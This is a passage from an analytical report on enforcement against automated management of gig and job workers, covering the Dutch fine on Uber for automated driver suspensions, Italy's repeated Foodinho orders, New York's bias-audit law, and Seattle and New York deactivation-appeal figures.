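The case began in France with a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later. The French authority received the complaint in June 2020, according to *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), the Dutch authority's first decision on it. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

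The authority found that software alone had made three kinds of decision: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, temporary suspensions for low customer ratings, and permanent removals for persistently low ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software flagged as fraud, for example, drivers who seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to inflate the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Both are inferences about a driver's intentions. Location data may look much the same for a driver who wants a higher fare and one who is avoiding a closed road, and nobody asked the driver before the suspension began. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

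Press reports differ on the years involved. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* and DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) both give 2020 to 2022, while Sterling gives 2018 to 2022. The longer period is almost certainly right, because the European Data Protection Board's official summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026), also gives it.

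The authority was stricter on temporary suspensions than the Amsterdam District Court, which in 2021 had treated such blocks as outside Article 22 of the GDPR. According to CNIL's summary, the authority reasoned that a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money. Temporary measures can greatly outnumber permanent ones. In 2022, Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, blocked more than eight accounts for each one it deactivated. If the authority's view survives Uber's appeal, Article 22 will cover many more decisions than it would under the District Court's reading.

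### What Uber disputes

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent removals. But the authority says software sometimes removed low-rated drivers permanently.

According to DutchNews, Uber says it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. That wording may be the newspaper's paraphrase and not an admission by Uber. Uber's records should settle the question. If an employee approved each closure, the company should be able to show who approved it, when, and what they looked at.

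The argument about permanent removals does not address the temporary suspensions, which make up much of the case. In its published replies, Uber does not deny that software alone imposed these suspensions. It says only that they were short. A three-day suspension would cost Samira, the invented Florence courier who earns €50 a day, €150, which is a large sum for someone whose rent is due, even if it is a small one for a court to consider.

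Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since in 2021 only 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings. This figure covers one year out of five and one of the two grounds for suspension, and the pandemic may have made 2021 unusual. More than 126 drivers joined the French complaint alone, though not necessarily over low ratings. According to The Next Web, the authority has not published a total for the automated suspensions, so nobody outside the case can tell whether they affected hundreds or tens of thousands of drivers.

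The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so the number of drivers did not determine its basic scale. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of that, or roughly one week's turnover, and a little under half the legal maximum.

The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The fine also does not show whether drivers now get fairer decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the violations, which presumably means that a person now takes part in suspensions that software used to impose alone. But that person may never clear a driver. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that review by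 Uber's staff in Kraków had been little more than a formality. To show an improvement, Uber or the authority would have to publish the share of flagged drivers whom reviewers cleared, and compare wrongful suspensions before and after the change.

The authority did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough in the Uber case, because it found none. It has been working on that question separately, and in a draft released for consultation in March 2025 it argued that people who assess automated decisions must have real power to overrule them and must use it when warranted. A case against a company whose employees approve every suspension within seconds would test that standard, and would require much more evidence than the Uber case because investigators would have to establish what the employees did.

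### Foodinho, inspected twice

The best way to find out whether enforcement changes a company is to inspect it again after the order. Italian inspectors did this at Foodinho, though apparently not as a planned test of the order's effect.

Inspectors from Italy's data protection authority first visited Foodinho in July 2019, on the authority's own initiative. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) reports that the company scored couriers from 0 to 100, based on their last 50 orders, and let those with higher scores see the booking calendar before the others. A separate system, which Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms* identifies as "Jarvis", assigned orders to couriers. Foodinho's parent company had not assessed the risks to couriers' privacy before using these systems, and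 had not documented why it thought an assessment unnecessary.

In June 2021 the authority held that Foodinho had breached Article 22(3) of the GDPR. According to GRC World Forums, the company had no procedures that let couriers obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. The authority ordered it to protect couriers' rights over automated decisions and to check that the data behind those decisions, including customers' feedback, were accurate and relevant. It set deadlines of 60 and 90 days and fined the company €2.6 million.

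The inspectors returned in December 2022, more than a year after those deadlines, because of press reports about the courier who had died in Florence. In November 2024 the authority again found a breach of Article 22(3) and fined Foodinho another €5 million. QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian news service for professionals, reports that the company still lacked measures to let couriers obtain human intervention or contest decisions. The authority now ordered it to have trained staff check the algorithms' decisions.

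Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the provisions behind each decision against Foodinho. In 2021 the authority cited eight articles of the GDPR. It cited six of them again in 2024, including those on automated decisions, security and impact assessments. The other two concern the company's register of its data processing and its duty to notify the authority of its data protection officer, so Foodinho had apparently corrected these administrative failings. The comparison is rough, because some of the repeated articles are very broad and a company can breach the same one in different ways.

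The inspection records give a more concrete picture:

| Practice | July 2019 | December 2022 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of customer ratings in a courier's score | 15% | 33% in Florence |
| Storage of couriers' data | Orders for four years after the contract ended; full routes for about ten months | Up to ten years, including location data |
| Live map | Staff could view couriers in every country where Glovo operated | Staff could still view any city where Glovo operated |
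| Human intervention and contestation | Breach of Article 22(3) | Breach of Article 22(3) |

Couriers were worse protected after the order than before it in at least two respects. The 2021 decision cited the GDPR's limit on how long companies may store data, but the company then began storing location data for ten years, much longer than before. It said that it based this period on the Italian civil code and needed the locations to justify couriers' invoices to the tax authorities. Customer ratings also came to count for more, at least in Florence, although the authority had ordered the company to check whether they were accurate. The order had not prohibited giving ratings more weight, but the higher weight means that any inaccuracy harms the courier more.

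In 2022, couriers could contact a support team to object to their ratings, but the app did not show which customer or delivery a bad rating came from. So Samira could have complained that her ratings were unfair in general, but she could not have pointed out that the customer who marked her down had given the wrong address.

Foodinho said its staff read couriers' replies before closing an account, so the repeated breach does not mean that nobody there ever looked at a case. The authority criticized automated decisions, particularly the scores and the allocation of orders. A company can have people review dismissals and still let software reduce a worker's hours or orders until she leaves.

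Foodinho argued that it had to send messages automatically because it had so many couriers. The authority rejected this, QuotidianoPiù reports, and held that the company must take suitable measures to comply whatever the size of its workforce. That is sensible, since a company could otherwise escape its duties by growing. The authority also banned further use of facial recognition to check couriers' identity. Foodinho had begun testing it in November 2020, two weeks after the authority formally notified it of the suspected violations from the first inspection.

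Garante Privacy investigated Deliveroo's Italian company as well as Foodinho. It inspected the company in June 2019 and in July 2021 issued an order over its handling of couriers' data. A single order does not allow a before-and-after comparison, so the Deliveroo case cannot show whether an order changes what a platform does.

### How long enforcement takes

Drivers who lost their income in 2018 had waited eight years when the authority fined Uber. The table shows how long each case took, measured from the first French complaint for the Uber cases and from the first inspection for the Italian ones.

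| Case | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: information for drivers | June 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 6 months |
| Uber: transfers of drivers' data to the United States | June 2020 | July 2024 | 4 years 1 month |
| Uber: automated suspensions and removals | June 2020 | August 2026 | 6 years 2 months |
| Foodinho: first decision | July 2019 | June 2021 | 1 year 11 months |
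| Foodinho: second decision | December 2022 | November 2024 | 1 year 11 months |
| Deliveroo | June 2019 | July 2021 | 2 years 1 month |

CNIL notes that the complainants added to the French complaint in 2021, so the part about automated decisions may be somewhat more recent than it appears in the table. That part would still have taken about five years.

The Uber cases were harder to organise than the Italian ones, in which the authority inspected a company in its own country and could decide when to start. The French authority had to pass the Uber complaint to the Dutch one, which began investigating the data transfers only in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The Dutch authority later had to show its draft decisions to other European authorities.

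Uber's right to defend itself explains only a small part of the delay. In the case about information for drivers, investigators finished their report in June 2022. Uber replied in writing that September and in person in January 2023. It finished its defence about six months after receiving the report, in a case that took 42 months.

The Dutch authority also waited until last to decide on the suspensions, which had cost drivers their income. Its 2023 decision covered matters such as the form drivers used to request their data, which was six menu steps deep in the app, partly under the heading "Legal concerns". Uber had explained the data only in English. It argued that French drivers could be expected to cope because their licensing exam tests English, and the authority replied that a candidate can make up for a poor English mark in other subjects. These obstacles mattered because a driver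 needs the data to contest a removal, but a driver without work might reasonably have wanted the authority to deal with the suspensions first.

The same decision is some evidence that an investigation can have an effect long before a fine. Uber introduced a simpler route to the form in February 2022, four months before the investigators finished, and the authority accepted that this ended that breach. The automated suspensions in the 2026 case also date from 2022 or earlier. But drivers had also sued Uber in Amsterdam during those years, so the investigation may not be why the company changed.

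The delay continues after the decision. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, and Sterling points out that appeals against large fines on technology companies often take years and end with a lower fine or none. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission ruled in September 2025 on the case of Mohammad Hotak, the Adelaide driver whom Uber had removed that April. The Commission decided one driver's case, while the Dutch authority examined a system used across Europe, but only Hotak's case moved fast enough to help someone who had just lost an income.

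Slow enforcement also increases what a company saves by delaying compliance. A thorough review of each block and deactivation at Foodinho would take about 54 more hours of work a day than a 30-second check. At an assumed €25 an hour, the quick check saves some €490,000 a year, or €980,000 over the two years that an Italian case takes. A fine of €2.6 million outweighs that saving only if the company expects at least a 38% chance of being fined. This crude estimate overstates the fine's deterrent effect, because the fine punished many breaches besides the lack of human intervention. The actual chance is probably far lower for most companies. According to official statistics cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, although most of those cases were presumably much less serious than Uber's.

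### New York's reliance on employers to report themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched for disclosures by 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audits from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to applicants from 13.

The low number does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law does not cover how they use them. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has one of these reasons or is ignoring the law, and neither can the city unless it asks. This is a basic weakness of self-disclosure, because inspectors have no audit to check if the employer does not publish one.

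Later counts were little better. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, or about ten companies.

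Employers could justify not publishing their audits by saying that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser put their audits aside for this reason after the city settled in April 2023 how much weight a tool must carry for the law to apply. They may have been right, but each employer judged its own case and did not have to show anyone the evidence.

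### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 over the two years from July 2023. The auditors interviewed city officials, read the enforcement agency's procedures, made test calls to the city's complaint line and repeated one of the agency's own reviews, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

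The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who carried them out, and the way companies posted the results. The figure does not show that over half the companies broke the law, because some may account for more than one of the 17 and no one has established that every potential violation was real.

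Even so, the gap is large, and secrecy can hardly explain it, since both sets of reviewers started from the companies' published audits. Disclosure is of little use if officials do not know how to interpret it, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

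The choice of companies was a bigger problem. The department had taken the 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply and could not have found one that had ignored the law.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers. To test this, the state auditors called the city's general helpline and tried to complain about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the auditors made 12 test calls and that there were two actual complaints in two years.

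If those figures are right, misdirected calls explain only a small part of the lack of complaints. Even if both complaints came by telephone and three-quarters of all callers were misdirected, only about eight people would have tried to complain in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants probably did not know there was anything to report. Unlike a driver whose app stops working, a rejected applicant learns only that the employer chose someone else. Employers are supposed to notify applicants about the software, so an employer that breaks the law by sending no notice also removes the most likely source of a complaint.

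The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Its budget may well have left it little choice, but it had hardly looked for evidence, so the lack of it means little. The department accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reading of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It may therefore handle complaints better but still receive almost none.

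Better enforcement would also not show that applicants get fairer decisions, because employers may keep using a tool with a poor result. To find out whether the law reduced bias, researchers would have to track the same tools over several years, including at employers that publish nothing, and check whether the gaps between groups narrowed.

Columbia News Service found that Local Law 144 had made some employers wary of using automated tools at all, even though the city was not enforcing it. A count of audits does not capture this effect. Those employers presumably now have people read résumés instead. These readers may be more or less fair than the software, but the law does not require anyone to check, because it requires audits only of tools.

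## Appeal records: how many decisions were reversed, and for whom

From July 2021 to January 2023, ride-hailing drivers in Seattle who lost their accounts could take their cases to the Driver Resolution Center. The city created it under the first American law to let such drivers legally challenge a deactivation, and the Drivers Union, a group affiliated with the Teamsters, ran it. The centre handled well over a thousand cases, and researchers could count how they ended, whereas court judgments and regulators' decisions seldom show the final outcome for more than a few workers.

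### What happened to 1,420 cases in Seattle

Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, analysed these cases (1,420 in total), surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, reports that about 80% of the drivers the centre assisted got their accounts back, and that the median suspension among those drivers was 111 days. The University of Washington and New America, a think tank, funded the research. The Drivers Union helped recruit drivers for the survey and focus groups but did not fund the study.

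The 111-day figure excludes drivers who never returned. If 80% of assisted drivers eventually returned, it took until 62.5% of those returners were back for half of all assisted drivers to be back (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The typical assisted driver therefore waited longer than 111 days.

Over half of the cases concerned what Schwartz called "minor" issues, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scan submitted where the company wanted the original, or a false finding from an automated background check. About 44% concerned safety, including passengers' complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry a passenger with a service animal. Some drivers lost their accounts over accidents that other people had caused, such as a collision with a drunk driver.

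The pandemic probably increased the number of paperwork cases. According to Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, many drivers had stopped working and lost their accounts when they tried to start again, and delays effectively halted the county's licensing process for four months. The centre noticed the pattern across its cases and helped secure a temporary pause in the enforcement of permits at the airport.

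If the assisted drivers had the same mix of cases as the full 1,420, renewed licences cannot explain the whole 80%. Even if every driver with a minor problem got their account back, that would account for only 56 drivers in 100. The other 24 must have come from the 44 with safety cases, which means about 55% of those drivers also regained their accounts. The share would be higher if some of the minor cases failed. But a driver who gets an account back has not necessarily been cleared, because a company may find it cheaper to settle a doubtful complaint than to investigate it.

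Lyft called the study's method flawed because it covered only the centre's cases and not "the other ways drivers had available to request a deactivation review". That is a good objection to reading 80% as the success rate of all appeals. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues read it that way in the introduction to their study of the union, although they later limit the figure to drivers who qualified for representation. The centre's cases leave out drivers who solved the problem without its help, such as one who uploaded a new licence and was working again the same evening, and drivers who gave up after Lyft refused them. The objection does not change the finding that most drivers the centre assisted were reinstated. Lyft could answer the wider question of how often appeals succeed by publishing how many drivers its own reviewers reinstate, and for what reasons.

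Anwar Abdella, who had driven full time for Uber for nearly ten years, waited about eleven months for Uber to restore his account. He told Yoon-Hendricks that two drunk passengers attacked him in September 2022 after he pulled over so that one of them could vomit. The passengers called the police, who found that he was not at fault and dropped the case. Uber had meanwhile deactivated his account, and he could not get an answer until the centre helped him get one in March. Uber restored the account in August. He kept driving for Lyft, but had so little work there that he compared it to a part-time job.

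### A fraud accusation over a mechanic's mistake

The Drivers Union's 2021 report describes how a company's internal appeal could fail even when the driver had the right document. A couple from Gambia bought a new 2022 car for $50,000 and planned to take turns driving it. They uploaded the registration, insurance and safety inspection form, but the company emailed to say it had closed the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple found that the mechanic, approved by both the city and the company, had entered the car's year as 2021 on the inspection form. The mechanic apologised and issued a new form, which the couple uploaded through the internal appeal with an explanation of the mistake. The company replied that after "careful review" it maintained its position and that its decision was final.

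The husband heard of the Drivers Union through other Gambians in Seattle and contacted it on Facebook. A representative helped him document what had happened, and the union's staff raised the case informally with the company, which reactivated the account and apologized.

The company already had the corrected form when it rejected the appeal, so the representative probably helped more by getting the case to someone who would compare the two versions than by supplying new facts. No outside panel ruled on the dispute, though the company knew that one could. The union chose this case for its annual report, so the case does not show how often internal appeals go this badly.

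ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that Uber denied a Chicago-area driver's appeal against her deactivation, and she could not make her car payments. She went to the television station, and days after its reporters asked Uber about her, the company restored her account and paid her an estimate of three months' lost earnings. Uber insisted that a human, not AI, had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". Uber promises in *Fairness in the driver seat* that a real person evaluates every appeal, but the person who evaluated hers got it wrong.

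The Drivers Union also reports that companies gave less information about their reasons after Seattle's ordinance took effect, although the ordinance clearly required them to explain. They often cited only a "violation of community guidelines", without a date or details. This may be because customer complaints were becoming a larger share of the cases, and companies are reluctant to reveal anything that might identify a passenger. Companies may also have avoided specific reasons because giving one is riskier once the driver has a right to contest it. As a result, the union's staff had to spend more time on each case, and drivers waited longer.

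Two other cases in the report depended on finding out what the accusation was. A driver from Afghanistan lost his account without explanation. The union's lawyers learned that the company's system had flagged a driving incident on a weekday, and he could prove that he drove only at weekends. A driver from Somalia spent five months seeking an answer before the company told him that customers had complained. The real reason was a problem with his documents. Both men got back to work. If the companies had told them the actual reason on the first day, they might not have needed lawyers.

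### Why drivers of colour won more often

Schwartz and colleagues found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. They interpret the difference as a sign that companies deactivate drivers of colour more often for "resolvable infractions". The Drivers Union press release *UW study* (2023) presents this as a finding of racial bias in how Uber and Lyft terminate drivers.

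Language barriers could produce the same difference. According to the press release, 83% of the surveyed drivers did not speak English as a first language. Suppose that companies suspend 100 white drivers and 100 drivers of colour, and that in each group 60 have paperwork problems and 40 face accusations. The centre wins 90% of paperwork cases and 60% of accusation cases in both groups. If 40 of the white drivers resolve their paperwork problems without the centre's help, the centre handles the group's other 20 paperwork cases and 40 accusation cases, and wins 42 of 60, or 70%. If only 10 of the drivers of colour do so, because fewer of them can follow the instructions in English, the centre handles 50 paperwork cases and 40 accusation cases, and wins 69 of 90, or 77%.

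In this example the companies suspend both groups on identical grounds, but their customer support serves one group worse. That would still be unfair, but the remedy would be support in more languages rather than different deactivation rules. A little evidence supports this explanation. Nine in ten of the drivers the union served in 2021 were people of colour, compared with an estimated 74% of the city's licensed drivers, so drivers of colour seem to have needed the centre more. However, the union directed its outreach at immigrant communities and helped drivers with much besides deactivation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing drivers suspended for the same reason, including those who never went to the centre.

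### Newer records from Washington State and Seattle

Washington's statewide system took over in January 2023, and the Drivers Union again represents the drivers. Its organisers told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that by late 2024 the union had helped get more than 1,400 drivers reactivated since the Seattle ordinance and had recovered more than $3.5 million for drivers.

That is about $2,500 for each reactivated driver, if all the money went to them. Seattle's rules entitled a driver to $200 a day if the company would neither supply earnings records nor accept the driver's own, which comes to $22,200 for a 111-day suspension. Part-time work and suspensions that were justified while they lasted may explain some of the difference, but it is so large that many drivers probably returned with little or no compensation. Most cases end in a negotiated settlement, and a driver behind on rent has a strong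 reason to take the account back without the money.

The union's total is also hard to reconcile with the Seattle study. If 80% of 1,420 drivers had returned by January 2023, that would be 1,136 drivers, leaving only about 260 of the union's total for nearly two years of the statewide system. Perhaps the centre fully assisted far fewer than 1,420 drivers, or the statewide system has restored few accounts, or the organisers were quoting an old total. According to the union's first report, the centre had represented 479 drivers by the end of 2021 and obtained 140 reactivations, or 29%, presumably because many cases were still open. The centre's reactivation rate can therefore be 29% or 80%, depending on when someone counts and which drivers they include.

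The statewide system also bars drivers from appealing a deactivation for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination, or driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023), an announcement by Washington's labour department (L&I), lists these exclusions and describes the terms for the state's estimated 35,000 Uber drivers. For other deactivations, a driver can appeal after losing access for three days or more, Uber must answer requests for information within two weeks, and the two sides have 30 days to settle before the formal process begins.

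The Gambian couple lost their account over alleged fraud, so under these terms they might have had no appeal. The department's current guidance, Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, refers to "willful or knowing" fraud. That wording protects an honest driver only if someone other than the company decides whether the accusation meets that standard. Companies can use the word broadly. An Uber representative conceded in Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery App Companies Oppose a City Council E-Bike Safety Bill Again* (2025) that Uber counts it as fraud when a New York delivery worker strays from the suggested route. If fraud cases cannot be appealed, a company that uses the label freely also keeps its most doubtful decisions out of the reversal rate.

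Seattle now collects better figures on delivery workers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) requires each company to report quarterly how many workers it deactivated and reinstated, how many challenged the decision, how many missed the deadline, and how long the challenges took. The city could use these numbers to estimate the share of workers who appeal. The model of review set out earlier had to use an invented figure of 40% for this share. However, the reports do not record whether a worker had a representative, or the race or language of deactivated workers, so they cannot be used to test the main findings of the ride-hailing study.

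Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research* summarises the city's first analysis of company records, which appeared in April 2026 and covers pay and orders, not deactivations. Even when the city publishes figures on deactivations, they will largely reflect the companies' own judgement of their decisions. According to the office's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city can enforce only the procedure for deactivations until June 2027, when it can begin investigating whether a company had a permissible reason.

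### New York: 90% reinstated or 95% locked out

Two organisations in New York City have published figures that seem to contradict each other. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals to Uber, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), a civil rights group, analysed a survey of 341 drivers who had lost their accounts. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that 95% of the 154 who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft.

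Both organisations have an interest in the result. Khafagy (2025), in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations*, reports that the Guild has received significant funding from Uber, though neither will disclose the amount, and that the Guild opposed a city bill to prohibit deactivation without just cause. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which collected the survey responses, helped draft that bill.

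| | Guild | AALDEF survey |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers counted | Those whose cases the Guild opened | Deactivated drivers who answered the Alliance's survey |
| Kinds of case | Often late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork | Customer complaints for 37% of those at Uber and 43% at Lyft |
| Result | 90% reinstated | 95% (Uber) and 98% (Lyft) of those who appealed still locked out |
| Link to the dispute over the bill | Has taken money from Uber; opposed the bill | Collected by the group that helped to draft the bill |

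The number of cases suggests that most of the Guild's successes did not involve serious accusations. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Josh Gold* (2024), an Uber executive told the city council in September 2024 that around 1% of drivers had been permanently deactivated so far that year. Wishnia cites roughly 80,000 active drivers, so 1% is about 800 people, a fifth of the number the Guild says it got reinstated in the full year. Uber could not confirm the Guild's figure and said it might include drivers who had lost their accounts more than a year before. A Guild spokesperson told Wishnia that companies often "permanently" deactivate drivers over late inspections or missing licensing papers, then reactivate them once the problem is fixed.

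Gold also testified that Uber typically restores access immediately once a driver supplies the required document. If so, many of the Guild's clients would have regained access without its help, though perhaps later. The Guild may still have helped confused drivers by telling them which document was missing.

The hardest disputes may never become cases. Khafagy reports that drivers accused of anything related to "safety" cannot go before the review panel that Uber set up with the Guild's input. Uber (2020) says it decides eligibility for the panel case by case. In *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, Khafagy (2025) also reports the Guild's statement that it had won every case that went to arbitration. A perfect record suggests that the Guild chose its cases carefully or that weak ones were settled.

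The survey has the opposite problem, because drivers who had been locked out for years had more reason to answer questions about deactivation than drivers who were back at work within a week. It therefore cannot show how often appeals fail in New York, but it shows that nearly 150 drivers had appealed to Uber and were still locked out. More than four-fifths of all respondents had worked for the apps for over five years. The Guild suggested that the responses resulted from "some kind of fraud", but neither Wishnia nor Khafagy reports any evidence of that.

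The two figures could describe the same city in the same year. Suppose 5,000 drivers appeal, 4,400 over paperwork problems and 600 over accusations. If 4,350 of the drivers with paperwork problems and 150 of the accused drivers regain access, 4,500 drivers (90%) return and 500 remain locked out. If a survey then reaches 150 of those 500 and only 8 of the 4,500 who are working again, 95% of its respondents are locked out. Neither headline figure shows that an accused driver in this example has only a 25% chance of regaining access.

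Gold also testified that Uber's in-app review centre resolved 95% of disputes within 72 hours. This figure doesn't show how many drivers won their disputes, because a quick refusal counts as a resolution just as a reinstatement does.

### Why a high reversal rate does not measure accuracy

Three invented apps each suspend 1,000 workers, and at each one 100 workers appeal and 80 win. All three have a reversal rate of 80%:

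| | App A | App B | App C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions that were wrong when made | 600 | 80 | 0 |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversals | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong suspensions left in place | 520 | 0 | 0 |
| Why the rate is high | Most suspensions are wrong | Nearly all who appeal have good cases | Workers renew expired documents |

Three very different apps could have the same reversal rate. App A makes very bad decisions, and few are corrected on appeal. App B is wrong about 8% of the workers it suspends, and all of those workers appeal and win. App C suspends only workers whose licences have expired, and reinstates them when they upload new ones.

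A low reversal rate also doesn't show that the original decisions were accurate. If App A told its reviewers to reject every appeal, its reversal rate would fall to zero and all 600 wrong suspensions would stand. A reversal doesn't prove that a suspension was wrong, since reviewers sometimes side with the worker by mistake, and companies sometimes restore an account because fighting the case would cost more.

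All three explanations probably contribute to Seattle's 80% rate. The three cases in the union's report were real errors, many other drivers only had to renew a document, and the centre represented only drivers who qualified for help. The rate shows that the company or an arbitrator thought many suspended drivers could safely or lawfully return, but it doesn't measure how many suspensions were wrong.

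To measure accuracy, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of all suspensions, including uncontested ones. If they looked at 400 and found 60 wrong, they would estimate the error rate at 15%, plus or minus roughly 3.5 percentage points. They would need the worker's account as well as the company's evidence. It would also be worth sampling complaints on which the company took no action, to see how often it wrongly left a driver on the app.

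### How to find out whether representation causes reversals

The Drivers Union credits representation for the 80%. The inspection form case supports this, because the company changed its answer once a representative was involved, on what appears to be the same evidence. But the rate covers only represented drivers, so it does not show how many would have returned without representation. A simple comparison with unrepresented drivers would not show this either, because the union chooses its cases, as in Australia, and drivers who seek help may be more determined than those who do not.

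A lottery would solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 drivers qualify for help, but the centre has only enough staff to see 500 of them in the next two months. It draws lots for the early appointments, and 400 of the 500 winners accept. After two months, 350 of the 500 winners (70%) have their accounts back, compared with 250 of the other 500 (50%), so the offer of early help raised the share by 20 percentage points. The comparison must include the 100 winners who declined, because those who accepted may have had stronger cases. If the offer made no difference to the 100, representation raised the share among those who accepted by 25 points (0.20 ÷ 0.80). The other 500 drivers would still get appointments later.

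New laws can also provide a comparison if researchers have figures from before and after the law, and from a similar city without it. Seattle's ordinance was poorly suited to this because it began during the pandemic, when licensing delays were also causing suspensions. New York City's law requiring notice before drivers lose their accounts might have offered a better comparison. It was due to take effect on 28 July 2026, but a judge blocked it that month while lawsuits by Uber and Lyft continue. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026), the judge thought the companies would probably show that the law severely impaired their contracts without serving a broad enough public interest.

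Seattle introduced independent review together with representation and a stricter standard for deactivation, so measuring the effect of independent review alone needs a separate test. A company could give a neutral arbitrator a random sample of the appeals its own staff had already decided, with the same files but without the outcomes. If the staff had reinstated 40% of the drivers and the arbitrator, applying the same rules, would reinstate 60%, the difference would come from who decides. The arbitrator could then decide a second random sample under a just-cause standard, to see how many more drivers would be reinstated, and a third after hearing from the drivers.

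## Surveys and workplace studies of whether workers can use their rights

Appeal records cover only the workers who appealed. They omit drivers who never learned why their accounts were closed or who gave up on the company's support line, so researchers have to ask workers directly. Surveys also reach the managers who are supposed to check the software, most of whom work for ordinary firms rather than app companies.

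### Managers who cannot follow the software

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. Even ordinary scheduling software counts as a tool. Tools that sanction poor performance are much rarer, at 14% across all six countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance.

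Surveys that count workers give lower figures than surveys that count firms. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, estimates that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) found that software allocates the working time of 24% of workers in the EU. The worker and firm figures are compatible, because a firm with 500 employees counts as a user even if its software schedules only 20 of them.

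Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. Managers who cannot follow the logic can hardly judge when to overrule the software. Their true share may be higher than 27%, since someone who accepts every recommendation is unlikely to notice that they cannot follow the logic. American managers, whose firms use the most tools, were also the most likely to report concerns.

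The OECD's summary reports that 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy, but it gives no figure for how many could override the software. A manager may feel more autonomous because she can ignore the software, or because she no longer has to ask her own boss. Managers' opinions of their own decisions are also weak evidence. In the University of Washington's résumé experiment, even people who rated the AI's advice as poor had often followed it. It would be more useful to ask managers how often they had departed from a recommendation in the past month, and whether anyone had then overruled them.

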